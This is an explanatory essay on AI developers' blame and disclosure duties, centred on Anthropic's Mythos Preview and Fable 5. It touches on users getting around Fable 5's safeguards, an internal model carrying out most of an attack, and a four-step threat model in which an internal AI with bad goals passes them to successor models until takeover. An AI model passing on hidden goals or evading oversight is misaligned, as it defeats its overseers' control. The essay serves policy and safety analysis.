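Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic took less than three months to go from saying that no existing safeguards were good enough to releasing a public version. On 2 June, Anthropic still said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had the safeguards needed for general release. A week later it released Fable 5, which it said at the launch passes questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model.

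Anthropic could say that it had not released the hacking abilities, because Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to block them. But the government reportedly acted three days later because users could get around those safeguards. That suggests Anthropic had better grounds for its caution on 2 June than for its confidence on 9 June.

### Warning or advertisement?

Some critics thought the April announcement was mainly marketing. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called it "very much a PR play by Anthropic" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. Anthropic had a commercial reason to impress people. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

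Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, also objected that Anthropic had published the model's successes without saying how often it raised false alarms. Anthropic's contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of the reports they checked, but they had checked only 198 out of thousands. The security company Aisle had also replicated many of the published findings with smaller, cheaper models.

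Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence two months later. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a step up over earlier models.

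The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on looking, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, received results from the model that contained one minor flaw and four false alarms.

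Anthropic's stated reason for holding the model back is therefore fairly well supported. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and the outside evidence is strongest for that ability. Schneier himself thought that people alarmed by the announcement were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing.

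A warning can be true even if the company giving it has a commercial motive. But if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, it would have wronged people in a different way from Boeing, by leading security staff to work on the wrong problems and making the next warning harder to believe.

Anthropic also gave outsiders a way to check some of its claims later. Over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired in April, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. For some flaws, they published a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had it in April. A match proves that Anthropic did not invent those flaws afterwards, but it doesn't show how many false alarms the model produced. Schneier still complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company's answer to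 requests for details was "trust us".

### How a warning can lower blame

People can protect themselves against a danger they know about. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI. If Anthropic had released the model without warning anyone, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time.

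Imposing a risk on people in secret is also unfair, because it deprives them of the chance to object, take precautions or ask the government to step in. Boeing's pilots never had that chance. A developer that announces the danger doesn't commit this wrong, even if the warning prevents no attacks.

But the warning was of little use to organisations that weren't among Anthropic's chosen partners. In April a regional bank or a medical device maker could read that its software probably contained flaws, but it could not use the model to find them. Schneier and Lie criticise Anthropic for deciding alone whose systems to defend first, and note that the people harmed by a mistake would have had no say. They wanted Anthropic to give access to more academics and specialists, who understand systems that its own engineers do not. Anthropic's expansion in June, which added power, water and healthcare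 organisations, partly met this objection.

A warning is not permission either. If a company tells the residents of a street that it is storing explosives in one of the houses, they can complain or move away, but they have not agreed to the risk. The company has been honest and has probably reduced the number of people who would die in an explosion, but it may still be to blame for choosing that house.

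### How it might raise blame

If thieves copied Mythos Preview and used it to shut down a hospital, Anthropic could not plead ignorance, because it had published an account of what the model could do. A critic might conclude that the announcement made Anthropic more blameworthy than a company that had kept quiet.

But a company that kept the same test results to itself would have known just as much, and would also have left the hospital unprepared. Disclosing the results makes the company's knowledge easier to prove, but it doesn't make the company more blameworthy. If courts and journalists treat easier proof as greater blame, companies have a reason to keep quiet about their results, much as they have a reason not to run tests when blame depends on knowledge.

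An announcement can create new duties. Anthropic said publicly that only selected organisations had the model, and others could reasonably plan on that basis. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access in April. If Anthropic was careless about access, it let down the people who had relied on its assurance, as well as exposing them to risk.

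The harder criticism is that Anthropic knew such a model would be dangerous and built it anyway. Carlini and colleagues write that they did not train the model specifically to hack, and that its hacking ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A month earlier, they had described the previous model as far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. The size of the jump may therefore have surprised them.

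The direction of Mythos Preview's capabilities should not have surprised Anthropic. The company had already caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it said in June that Mythos Preview continued a trend it had been warning about for some time. If foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough for responsibility, as Fischer and Tognazzini think, Anthropic foresaw enough before it finished training the model.

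Anthropic answers that someone else would soon have built a similar model. In June it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, building one first and giving it to defenders would allow them more time to prepare. The prediction looks reasonable, since OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI also limited the model's strongest abilities to trusted testers at first.

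The trouble with this answer is that every developer can give it. If each builds a dangerous model because the others will, they all help bring the danger closer and none accepts any blame. The answer is more convincing when a developer uses its lead to help defenders, as Anthropic did with up to $100 million of free use. It also depends on keeping the model away from attackers, because defenders have no head start if attackers have the same tool.

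### The models that only employees can use

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. An internal model is one that a company has trained and uses or tests but has not released. Companies keep models internal partly because engineers need time to add safeguards and make them cheaper to run. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) adds that a company may not want to give its rivals a tool that speeds up AI research.

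The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles about every four months, as METR's recent figures suggest, a model two months ahead could do tasks about 1.4 times as long. The institute thinks the gap is probably growing, because companies now often let selected defenders use a model before releasing it to everyone.

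Two months is an estimate of how far ahead the models are in ability, and a company can keep an individual model internal for longer. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. The public waited 15 weeks from the first internal use of Mythos until Fable 5, which had weaker hacking abilities by design.

A model kept internal can still cause harm. Thieves may steal it or employees may misuse it, and an internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. A company can also use it to build an even more capable successor, and *Beware delaying public deployment* focuses mainly on this risk.

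1. A company uses an internal model to do much of its AI research.
2. If the model has bad goals, or serves only a few people, it can pass those goals on to the models it helps to build.
3. Outsiders see only older models, so they don't realise how fast AI is advancing.
4. By the time the company releases a model capable of taking over, it may be too late to stop it.

The essay argues that holding back the public version while staff keep using the internal one leaves the most important danger in place. It recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use. It also argues that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

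Anthropic could reply that people can learn about a model without using it. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling. The essay questions whether such disclosure is enough and argues that limited access for outsiders misses most of the benefits of a full release. This objection has some merit, since Google's researchers got far better results from GPT-4 Turbo than Meta had, and thousands of users may discover abilities that neither a company nor its chosen testers thought to look for.

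The case against release is that some users will be criminals. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. It also accepts that a released model helps rivals with their own AI research, which it describes as perhaps the largest drawback. Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 within hours or days because it ran the model on its own service, but it could not have undone an attack that had already happened.

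Treating information and access separately resolves much of this disagreement. Independent testers can measure an internal model's hacking ability and publish the score without giving anyone the model. Companies can currently avoid even this testing. The America First Policy Institute points out that a voluntary US testing scheme, set up by an executive order on 2 June, applies to models that developers plan to release to outside partners, so it may not cover a model that never leaves the company. The institute suggests that companies report the abilities of their best internal models to the government, perhaps every month, which would inform officials but not necessarily the public.

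### What two companies said about cryptography

Late in 2026 two companies had to decide how much to reveal about a danger their unreleased models had uncovered. Each had discovered, independently of the other, that certain cryptographic methods used to secure internet traffic have mathematical flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had told the US government first and consulted it about "what to disclose and when". They did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

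They did tell the public what to do. The weaknesses do not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and relies on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to it by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that American, British and Australian agencies had already urged others to move faster.

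The companies have a good reason to keep the methods secret. A software maker can often repair a flaw in weeks, but replacing a weak algorithm means changing every system that uses it, which can take years. Until then, a published method would mostly help attackers. It might even help them afterwards, since they could use it to read encrypted messages they had already recorded.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could study them without endangering anyone. The difference between July and December suggests that Anthropic was responding to the danger of publication and did not simply prefer secrecy.

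The arguments for and against naming the algorithms are more evenly balanced. Naming them would tell attackers where to look, and two laboratories have already shown that there are flaws to find. But without the names, an organisation can't work out which of its systems to replace first. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) gives the example of Bitcoin, whose signatures depend on a kind of mathematics that the statement neither includes nor rules out. People who own bitcoin therefore don't know whether the warning applies to them.

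The official warnings of 2 December did not make the risk much clearer. The National Security Agency (NSA) described the discoveries in one notice as "a significant threat", but in a joint statement with two other agencies it found no "immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if attacks are difficult now but likely to get easier. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that researchers expected the attacks to improve. But the public can't tell whether the agencies meant this.

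The reason for keeping the dates secret is less clear. The companies say that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot judge this without knowing when the companies found them. The dates might reveal something about how quickly a model can find such weaknesses, but this seems much less useful to an attacker than the method.

### Who is owed the truth, and how much of it

Withholding a fact from the public is justified when publishing it would help attackers more than it would help people protect themselves, and when someone able to reduce the danger already knows it. It should last only as long as both remain true. Anthropic's handling of software flaws in April comes close to this standard. The company sends the details to the people who maintain the software and promises to publish them within 135 days. The December statement sets no date for revealing more. A fixed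 deadline would be riskier in that case, but the companies could at least commit to reviewing the decision regularly with someone independent.

Secrecy is also less valuable when others are likely to make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. If a rival could find the weaknesses next month, the companies' silence gives defenders only a month to fix them.

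A company owes different people different amounts of information. Those who can fix a flaw need the technical details. People who depend on the affected system need to know how serious the danger is and what they can do about it, and the wider public needs to know roughly what the company is withholding and why. The company should not give any of them a false or misleading account, because it can refuse to answer a question without encouraging a false belief.

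A company owes a government more detail than it owes the public, because a government can organise a defence and check the company's claims. But a government doesn't protect everyone's interests equally. The NSA protects American networks and also spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries have not repaired. Its public call to change systems is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep this weakness for its own use. Still, people in other countries use the same cryptography, and a company doesn't meet its obligations to them by telling only the US government. Their governments also need enough detail to protect them.

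The same reasoning applies to an internal model. Once Anthropic knew that Mythos could endanger people, it owed them an account of what the model could do, though not a copy of it. It also owed them an honest account of how well it was guarding the model, since they could not guard it themselves.

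## A formula for dividing blame by knowledge and cost

An executive who has read a worrying test report seems more to blame for a bad release than a colleague who hasn't. A developer that could have prevented a harm cheaply seems more to blame than one that would have had to close down to prevent it. It is hard to say how much more, but computer scientists who study causation have proposed formulas that express such differences as a number between 0 and 1. The exact numbers don't deserve much trust, but calculating them helps to separate the facts on which a judgment of blame depends.

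### From an election to a boardroom

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) begins with 11 people voting for either Mr B or Mr G. If Mr B wins 6–5, any one of his voters could have changed the result by switching sides. If he wins 11–0, five of his voters would have had to switch, making it 6–5, before any one of the others could change the result.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that person. In the 6–5 election k is 0, so each of Mr B's voters has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election k is 5, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. People who voted for the loser have none, because their votes did not cause the result.

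Suppose five executives vote on whether to release an AI model. Release requires three approvals, and all five approve. The model then helps an intruder shut down a hospital. For any one executive's vote to have been decisive, two of the others would have had to vote no, so k is 2 and each executive's responsibility is 1/3.

Unlike responsibility in this sense, blame depends on what she knew. It is the responsibility she should expect to have, given her beliefs before she acts. This is the average of her responsibility across the situations she thinks possible, with more weight given to the more likely ones.

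Suppose she is sure that her colleagues will approve, but thinks there is only a 10% chance that the release will lead to a serious attack. Her responsibility is 1/3 if there is an attack and zero if there isn't, so her blame is 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.033. Another executive casts the same vote with the same result, but he has seen an internal test and thinks an attack is 90% likely. His blame is 0.9 × 1/3, or 0.3, which is nine times hers.

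The executives' blame also depends on how they expect their colleagues to vote. If the executive who saw the test thought each colleague was as likely to refuse as to approve, his own vote would have a good chance of being decisive. His expected responsibility if the model is dangerous would then rise from 0.33 to about 0.52, and his blame from 0.3 to 0.47.

The answer also depends on how one describes the situation. If two of the others always copy the executive's vote, his refusal would have changed three votes and stopped the release, so his responsibility is 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two closely related models of the same events can give different answers. He counts this as an advantage, because people then have to argue about which model describes the world better. Here, they would have to find out how much influence the executive had.

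### The beliefs she ought to have had

The executive who put the danger at 10% may have received the test report and never opened it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill patients with high blood pressure. His blame for a patient's death is 0 if it is calculated from what he believed. But the danger is well documented, so a lawyer could argue that he should have known about it and checked the patient's blood pressure. The doctor's blame is high when calculated from the beliefs he would then have had.

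The executive's blame likewise depends on which beliefs go into the calculation.

| Beliefs used to judge the executive | Chance of a serious attack | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she believed when she voted | 10% | 0.03 |
| What she would have believed after reading the report | 90% | 0.30 |
| What she believes after the attack | 100% | 0.33 |

Legal theorists have used all three kinds of belief. Judging her by the first would reward her for leaving the report unopened, and judging her by the last would blame her for lacking hindsight. The second is fairest if she had a good reason to open the report. It is harder to apply if nobody ran the test, because someone must estimate what a reasonable test would have shown. If that test would have led her to think an attack was 60% likely, her blame is 0.2.

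The formula doesn't determine what she ought to have believed, so Zimmerman and defenders of the capacity view could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which row to use. Zimmerman would ask whether she once knowingly did wrong by ignoring her inbox, while defenders of the capacity view would ask whether she could and should have read the report.

Hindsight is more useful for working out damages. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Joe sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises people's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Glenn catches a cold that costs him $300. Nobody can tell whether he would have caught it anyway, but the spray accounts for 10 of every 30 such colds, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and his share of the cost is $100. A court could use the same method for the families whose messages a spam filter lost. If a better setting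 would have saved one lost message in five, each family would receive a fifth of its loss.

### What it would have cost to act differently

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what else a person could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) add these alternatives and their cost in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. In their example, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. He did nothing, and Tom died. Tom's survival depended entirely on Bob's choice, but we don't usually blame people for refusing to sacrifice their lives.

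Their formula compares what someone did with an alternative:

blame = added chance of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

The added chance is how much more likely the harm was than under the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and it determines how much the extra cost reduces blame. If the alternative would have cost nothing extra, the fraction is 1 and blame equals the added chance. If its extra cost is nearly as large as N, blame is close to 0.

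Suppose a developer releases a model immediately, with a 25% chance of a serious attack. Adding safeguards first would have cut the chance to 5%, so immediate release adds 0.20 to the probability. Let N be 100, and let the engineers' extra work cost 10. The developer's blame is 0.20 × (100 − 10)/100, or 0.18. If the delay would also have let a rival launch first, and the developer counts that loss as another 50, the total cost is 60 and the blame falls to 0.20 × (100 − 60)/100, or 0.08.

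When there are several alternatives, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the one that gives the highest blame. The developer might also have sold the model only to vetted customers at first, which would have cost 10 and cut the chance of an attack from 25% to 13%. Compared with that alternative, its blame is 0.12 × 90/100, or 0.108, which is more than 0.08. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by citing the cost of the most thorough precaution if it also skipped a low-cost one that would have reduced the risk by over half as much.

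The developer could also have published an honest description of the model. Suppose hospitals that read it would have repaired their flaws, cutting the chance of an attack from 25% to 15%, and the developer would have lost sales worth 5. The developer's blame for staying silent instead is then 0.095. If nobody would have acted on the description, silence added nothing to the chance of an attack, so this part of the blame for the attack is 0. The developer has still deceived its customers, but that is a separate wrong, as it was for Boeing.

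The choice of N matters a great deal. With N at 1,000, the figures for extra costs of 10 and 60 are 0.198 and 0.188, so cost hardly matters. With N at 61, they are 0.167 and 0.003. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the choice is somewhat subjective and expect it to vary with the situation. One sensible rule would be to use a larger N for a worse harm, because otherwise the formula treats a 20% chance of rude emails the same as a 20% chance of a hospital shutdown.

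The number also measures blame for only one outcome at a time. Most people think it reasonable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. On this measure, the person who diverts it is fully blameworthy for the one death, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need a separate account of intention to explain why we judge the act more kindly. Likewise, if a model prevented ten attacks and enabled one, its developer would bear some blame for the one, but that figure would not measure blame for the release as a whole.

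### Should pressure from rivals count?

The developer's blame falls by more than half if losing a lead over a rival counts as a cost. Under the formula it does, because costs depend on the person's preferences. But then the more a developer cares about winning, the less it is to blame for endangering people to win.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow a judge to replace a person's beliefs with better ones. They would not use a drunk driver's estimate of the risk, even if he sincerely thought an accident unlikely. Costs need the same correction, because a company is not entitled to profit it could make only by exposing others to unreasonable danger. A restaurant that throws out spoiled meat may lose an evening's business to a competitor, but that loss does not make serving the meat any more acceptable.

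Other effects of competition deserve more weight. A delay that a large company could easily afford might bankrupt a small one and put its staff out of work. This higher cost somewhat reduces the small company's blame. But a company may have created much of the pressure itself, for instance by promising investors a launch date it could meet only by cutting the tests short, and that promise should not count as an excuse. The people who judged the fictional bank robbery didn't accept competition as an excuse either, since they heavily blamed the developer who released a dangerous system to beat its competitors.

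Rivals can also reduce a developer's blame. If they are likely to cause the harm anyway, the developer's own actions add less to the chance of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a group of fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. A fisherman who reasonably believes that the others will overfish anyway can expect his own restraint to save very few fish, so his blame is low.

AI developers could say the same. Imagine five of them, each sure that the other four will release similar models. If one held back, the chance of a serious attack would fall only from 25% to 24%. Even ignoring cost, each developer's blame is 0.01, for a total of 0.05. Yet if all five had held back, the chance would have fallen to 5%, a difference of 0.20. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this kind of result "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent, whose blame is close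 to 1. They leave open how to divide that blame among the fishermen.

For developers, it helps to consider alternatives to holding back alone, such as offering to delay if rivals do, sharing safeguards with them or supporting a rule that binds everyone. If one of these would have had a fair chance of working, not trying it raised the chance of harm by much more than 0.01. The excuse that rivals would have done it anyway is stronger for a developer that tried to stop them.

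### Blame is not a pie

Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, a person's blame can shrink because other people join in. If the board has three executives and all three must approve, the one who saw the test has a blame of 0.9. If two more executives join and also approve, but the decision still requires only three votes, his blame falls to 0.3, even though he knows and does the same things as before.

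Zimmerman rejected this way of thinking in the 1980s. He denies that anyone's responsibility for an outcome falls merely because others are responsible too, though people talk as if a fixed amount were divided among them like a pie. On his view, someone who shoots a man dead is no less responsible because a second killer fired a fatal shot at the same moment.

Chockler and Halpern's numbers need not add up to 1 (in the 6–5 election they add up to 6), so they aren't literally slices of a pie. But they still shrink in the way Zimmerman objects to, and the rules for approval show how odd the results can be. The table assumes all five executives approve and gives the figures for one who thought an attack 90% likely.

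| Approvals needed | k | Responsibility | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/5 | 0.18 |

In the last row, any executive could have released the model alone, yet each gets the least blame there. A company could protect its executives from blame by letting each approve a release alone and then having all of them sign.

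Chockler and Halpern see some of these difficulties. They note that American courts don't usually reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility because there was another. If two people break a $100 bottle and one of them has no money, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other. They also suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. That seems right, because the number is useful for describing how close a person came to being able to prevent the outcome alone, but it doesn't measure their share of the blame.

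The table still has a practical use when read this way. A company that wants its executives to take a release decision seriously should require all of them to approve it, because then any one of them can stop the release, so none can shift the blame to the others.

### Can one cause be more of a cause than another?

Bernstein's *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* shows how hard it is to say who contributed more to an outcome. This matters because a defender of the formula might say that blame should follow causal contribution, and that some people contribute more than others. In Bernstein's example, two assassins, unaware of each other, each shoot a victim. In one version, either bullet alone would have killed him. In the other, he is unusually hardy, and it takes both bullets to kill him.

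On one view, each assassin contributes more when one bullet is enough, because each has done everything needed to kill. On another, each contributes more when both bullets are needed, because either assassin could have saved the victim by not firing. Chockler and Halpern's formula fits the second view, giving each assassin 1/2 when one bullet is enough and 1 when both are needed. Bernstein thinks both views are reasonable and doesn't choose between them. She also argues that leading theories of causation can't capture the differences in contribution that matter morally. For example, a scientist who hoists a missile onto its launch pad for a test transfers far more energy to it than the politician who then presses the button, but the politician is more responsible for the launch.

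Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, concludes that the question of which cause contributes more has no answer. Her example is a bean dish flavoured with cilantro. The beans make up most of the dish, but any beans would do, while nothing can replace the small amount of cilantro. She thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the beans or the cilantro contribute more overall.

Philosophers disagree about how to measure causation. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, survey at least seven kinds of proposal. Alex Kaiserman, who shares Zimmerman's view of the pie, measures how close a cause comes to being sufficient, while others measure how close it comes to being necessary. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees count the ways of bringing about the outcome in which a person's action was needed.

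Suppose a chief executive has two votes, three colleagues have one vote each, and a release needs three votes. All four people approve. Among the combinations of approvals that would have been enough, the chief executive's approval is necessary in six and each colleague's in two, so on Braham and van Hees's approach the chief executive contributes three times as much as each colleague. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, all four have a responsibility of 1/2, because one other person would have to change sides before any of them became decisive.

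Baron and colleagues think that degrees of blame can be justified without degrees of causation. If one firm's waste does most of the damage to a lake and another's adds a single drop, the first can be more to blame because it caused more pollution, whether or not it was also more of a cause. The same reasoning works for two AI models that attack different numbers of hospitals. It doesn't help with five executives who approve a single release, because the harm doesn't divide into a separate portion for each of them. But they still differ in what they knew, what else they could have done and what it would have cost them, and those differences are enough to make some more blameworthy than others.

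### Luck

Bernstein also describes two careless drivers. One kills a pedestrian who steps in front of the car, and the other gets home safely. Only the first is responsible for a death, though both drove equally badly. She adds that luck can affect how much someone contributes to a harm as well as whether the harm happens. The assassins can't control how hardy their victim is, and an executive can't control how many colleagues vote with her.

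Both formulas base blame on beliefs and chances before the act, which removes much of this luck. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

The formula assigns equal blame to two companies that release equally dangerous models with the same knowledge, even if an intruder uses only one of the models. Boeing would likewise deserve as much blame as an equally deceitful manufacturer whose sensors never failed. *Against resultant moral luck* (2022) also rejects the idea that an outcome beyond people's control can make them more responsible, and argues that a graded notion of causation counts against that idea.

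Many people will still feel that the company whose model shut down a hospital has more to answer for. It does, because it owes the hospital an explanation and help with repairs, and the lucky company has no such obligations. This difference can explain much of the feeling, but it doesn't make the unlucky company's decision any worse than the other's.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about public officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing, where teams build programs partly from other people's work and a failure can rarely be traced to one person. Porter and colleagues consider AI an especially severe case because so many people influence how a system behaves.

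Part of the problem is finding out who did what, but the problem can remain even when the facts are clear. If an executive is certain that all four colleagues will approve a release, she can't reduce the chance of an attack by voting no. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, her added chance is therefore 0, and so is everyone else's. If voting were all they could do, the five could approve a release that one of them thought 90% likely to end in an attack, and nobody would be to blame under the formula.

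The executive who saw the test, however, could also show it to the others. If that had an even chance of stopping the release, his silence added 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, to the chance of an attack. With a cost of 10, his blame is about 0.41. His knowledge therefore raises his blame in two ways, because it made the danger clear to him and gave him a way to prevent it that his colleagues did not have.

Sometimes nobody knows because nobody was assigned to find out. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give the example of a conference paper that receives no review. The reviewer is responsible if the organisers assigned the paper to one. Otherwise the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. A manager who never made anyone responsible for testing a model's hacking ability is in the same position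 as the chair.

If the chair fell ill and nobody appointed a replacement, the question of who is responsible moves up another level. Jiang and Naumov prove that this can't go on for ever if a fixed number of people each act once, in order and knowing what earlier people did. Under those conditions, somebody is always responsible at some level. In real companies, people act at the same time and often don't know what others have decided. The proof still suggests putting decisions in a definite order and telling each person what has already happened. Blaming the whole group is less effective, because its members can blame one another.

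### Can a company know something?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, partly because its judgments can differ from those of every member. Suppose a company will release a model only if the model has been adequately tested, has working safeguards and is well guarded against theft. Three executives vote on each condition.

| | Tests adequate | Safeguards work | Well guarded | Ready for release |
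| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First executive | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second executive | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third executive | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No executive thinks the model is ready, but a majority accepts each condition for release, so the company releases it. If the safeguards then fail, it would be strange to say that the decision was simply the executives' own view. List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. This company appears to meet all three requirements.

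Pettit's best-known example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found poor practice throughout the company that ran it. Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter, but the case collapsed, partly because communication within the company was so bad that prosecutors could not show the defendants knew other ferries had sailed with their doors open.

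Porter and colleagues, who ultimately reduce a company's agency to that of its members, could reply that somebody created or tolerated the disorder. Executives who let a company run without proper reporting lines can be to blame for what it later fails to notice. This reply will often succeed, and it is a good reason to look first for individuals to blame. But the people who set up the system may have left years ago, or each may have made a small, reasonable decision. Blaming the company then seems more accurate than exaggerating the fault of whoever is still there.

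To apply either formula to a company, one has to decide what the company believed. Of the five executives in the earlier example, one thought an attack 90% likely and the other four thought it 10% likely, an average of 26%. If the company could have prevented the attack at a cost of 10, using the average gives it a blame of about 0.23. But the test was in the company's files, and anyone who read it would have put the likelihood at 90%, which gives a blame of 0.81.

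Averaging employees' beliefs would let a company reduce its blame by telling fewer people about bad results. A better standard is what the company would have believed if its staff had shared what they reasonably could. This standard would count against OpenAI, whose leaders restarted a test without learning what other staff had found days earlier. It would not require a company to know every employee's passing suspicions, because no organisation could collect and check them all.

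Punishing a company hurts employees and shareholders who did nothing wrong, just as sending a person to prison hurts an innocent family. This harm is a reason to choose penalties carefully, for example by ordering a company to change its procedures, but it doesn't show that the company was blameless.

### What is left for the engineer

Blaming the company doesn't clear the people in it, since blaming one party doesn't reduce the blame another deserves. For example, an engineer might run the test and conclude that an attack is 90% likely. The figures below are invented and assume that reporting the result has a 30% chance of stopping the release, while a public warning after the executives have overruled her has a 10% chance.

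| The engineer's position | What she could still do | Added chance if she doesn't | Extra cost to her | Blame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She has told nobody | Report the result | 0.27 | 10 | 0.24 |
| She has told nobody and expects to lose her job if she does | Report the result | 0.27 | 60 | 0.11 |
| She has reported it and the executives have overruled her | Warn the public | 0.09 | 80 | 0.02 |

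Most of her blame depends on whether she passes on what she knows. Once she has, her remaining options would require large personal sacrifices and are unlikely to work. The Boeing engineer who asked whether MCAS could handle a faulty sensor was in roughly this position after colleagues dismissed the question. An engineer who falsifies a result is much more to blame, because she could have been honest with little sacrifice and nobody else may have been able to catch the error.

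The engineer in the second row has an excuse that her employer created. A company that punishes people for reporting dangers makes their silence easier to forgive, but it also makes itself more blameworthy, because it could easily have made reporting safe. Porter and colleagues similarly argue that a role should be clear, achievable and compatible with a person's other duties. A manager therefore shouldn't order an engineer to deliver a product on time if she can do it only by neglecting safety. If she meets the deadline anyway, she may still share the blame, but the manager can't defend himself by saying that she was the one who skipped the test.

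## Laws that ask more of larger developers and forbid misleading statements

In 2025 California made it illegal for the developers of the largest AI models to fire or otherwise punish some of their safety staff for reporting dangerous test results. The same law forbids these developers to mislead anyone about the most serious dangers of their models, and gives extra duties to the larger companies among them.

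A developer can have a heavier duty without deserving heavier blame. A surgeon owes her patient far more than a passer-by does, but she isn't to blame if she does everything she ought to and the patient dies. The law can set a developer's duties before anything goes wrong, but how much blame the developer deserves for falling short depends on why it fell short.

### What California and New York require

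The rules are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. They apply to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

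| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as its intended uses | Also summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside testers |
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
| Models used inside the company | No separate duty | Send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
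| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt | The same |
| Public statements | Do not mislead about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Also do not mislead about following the framework |
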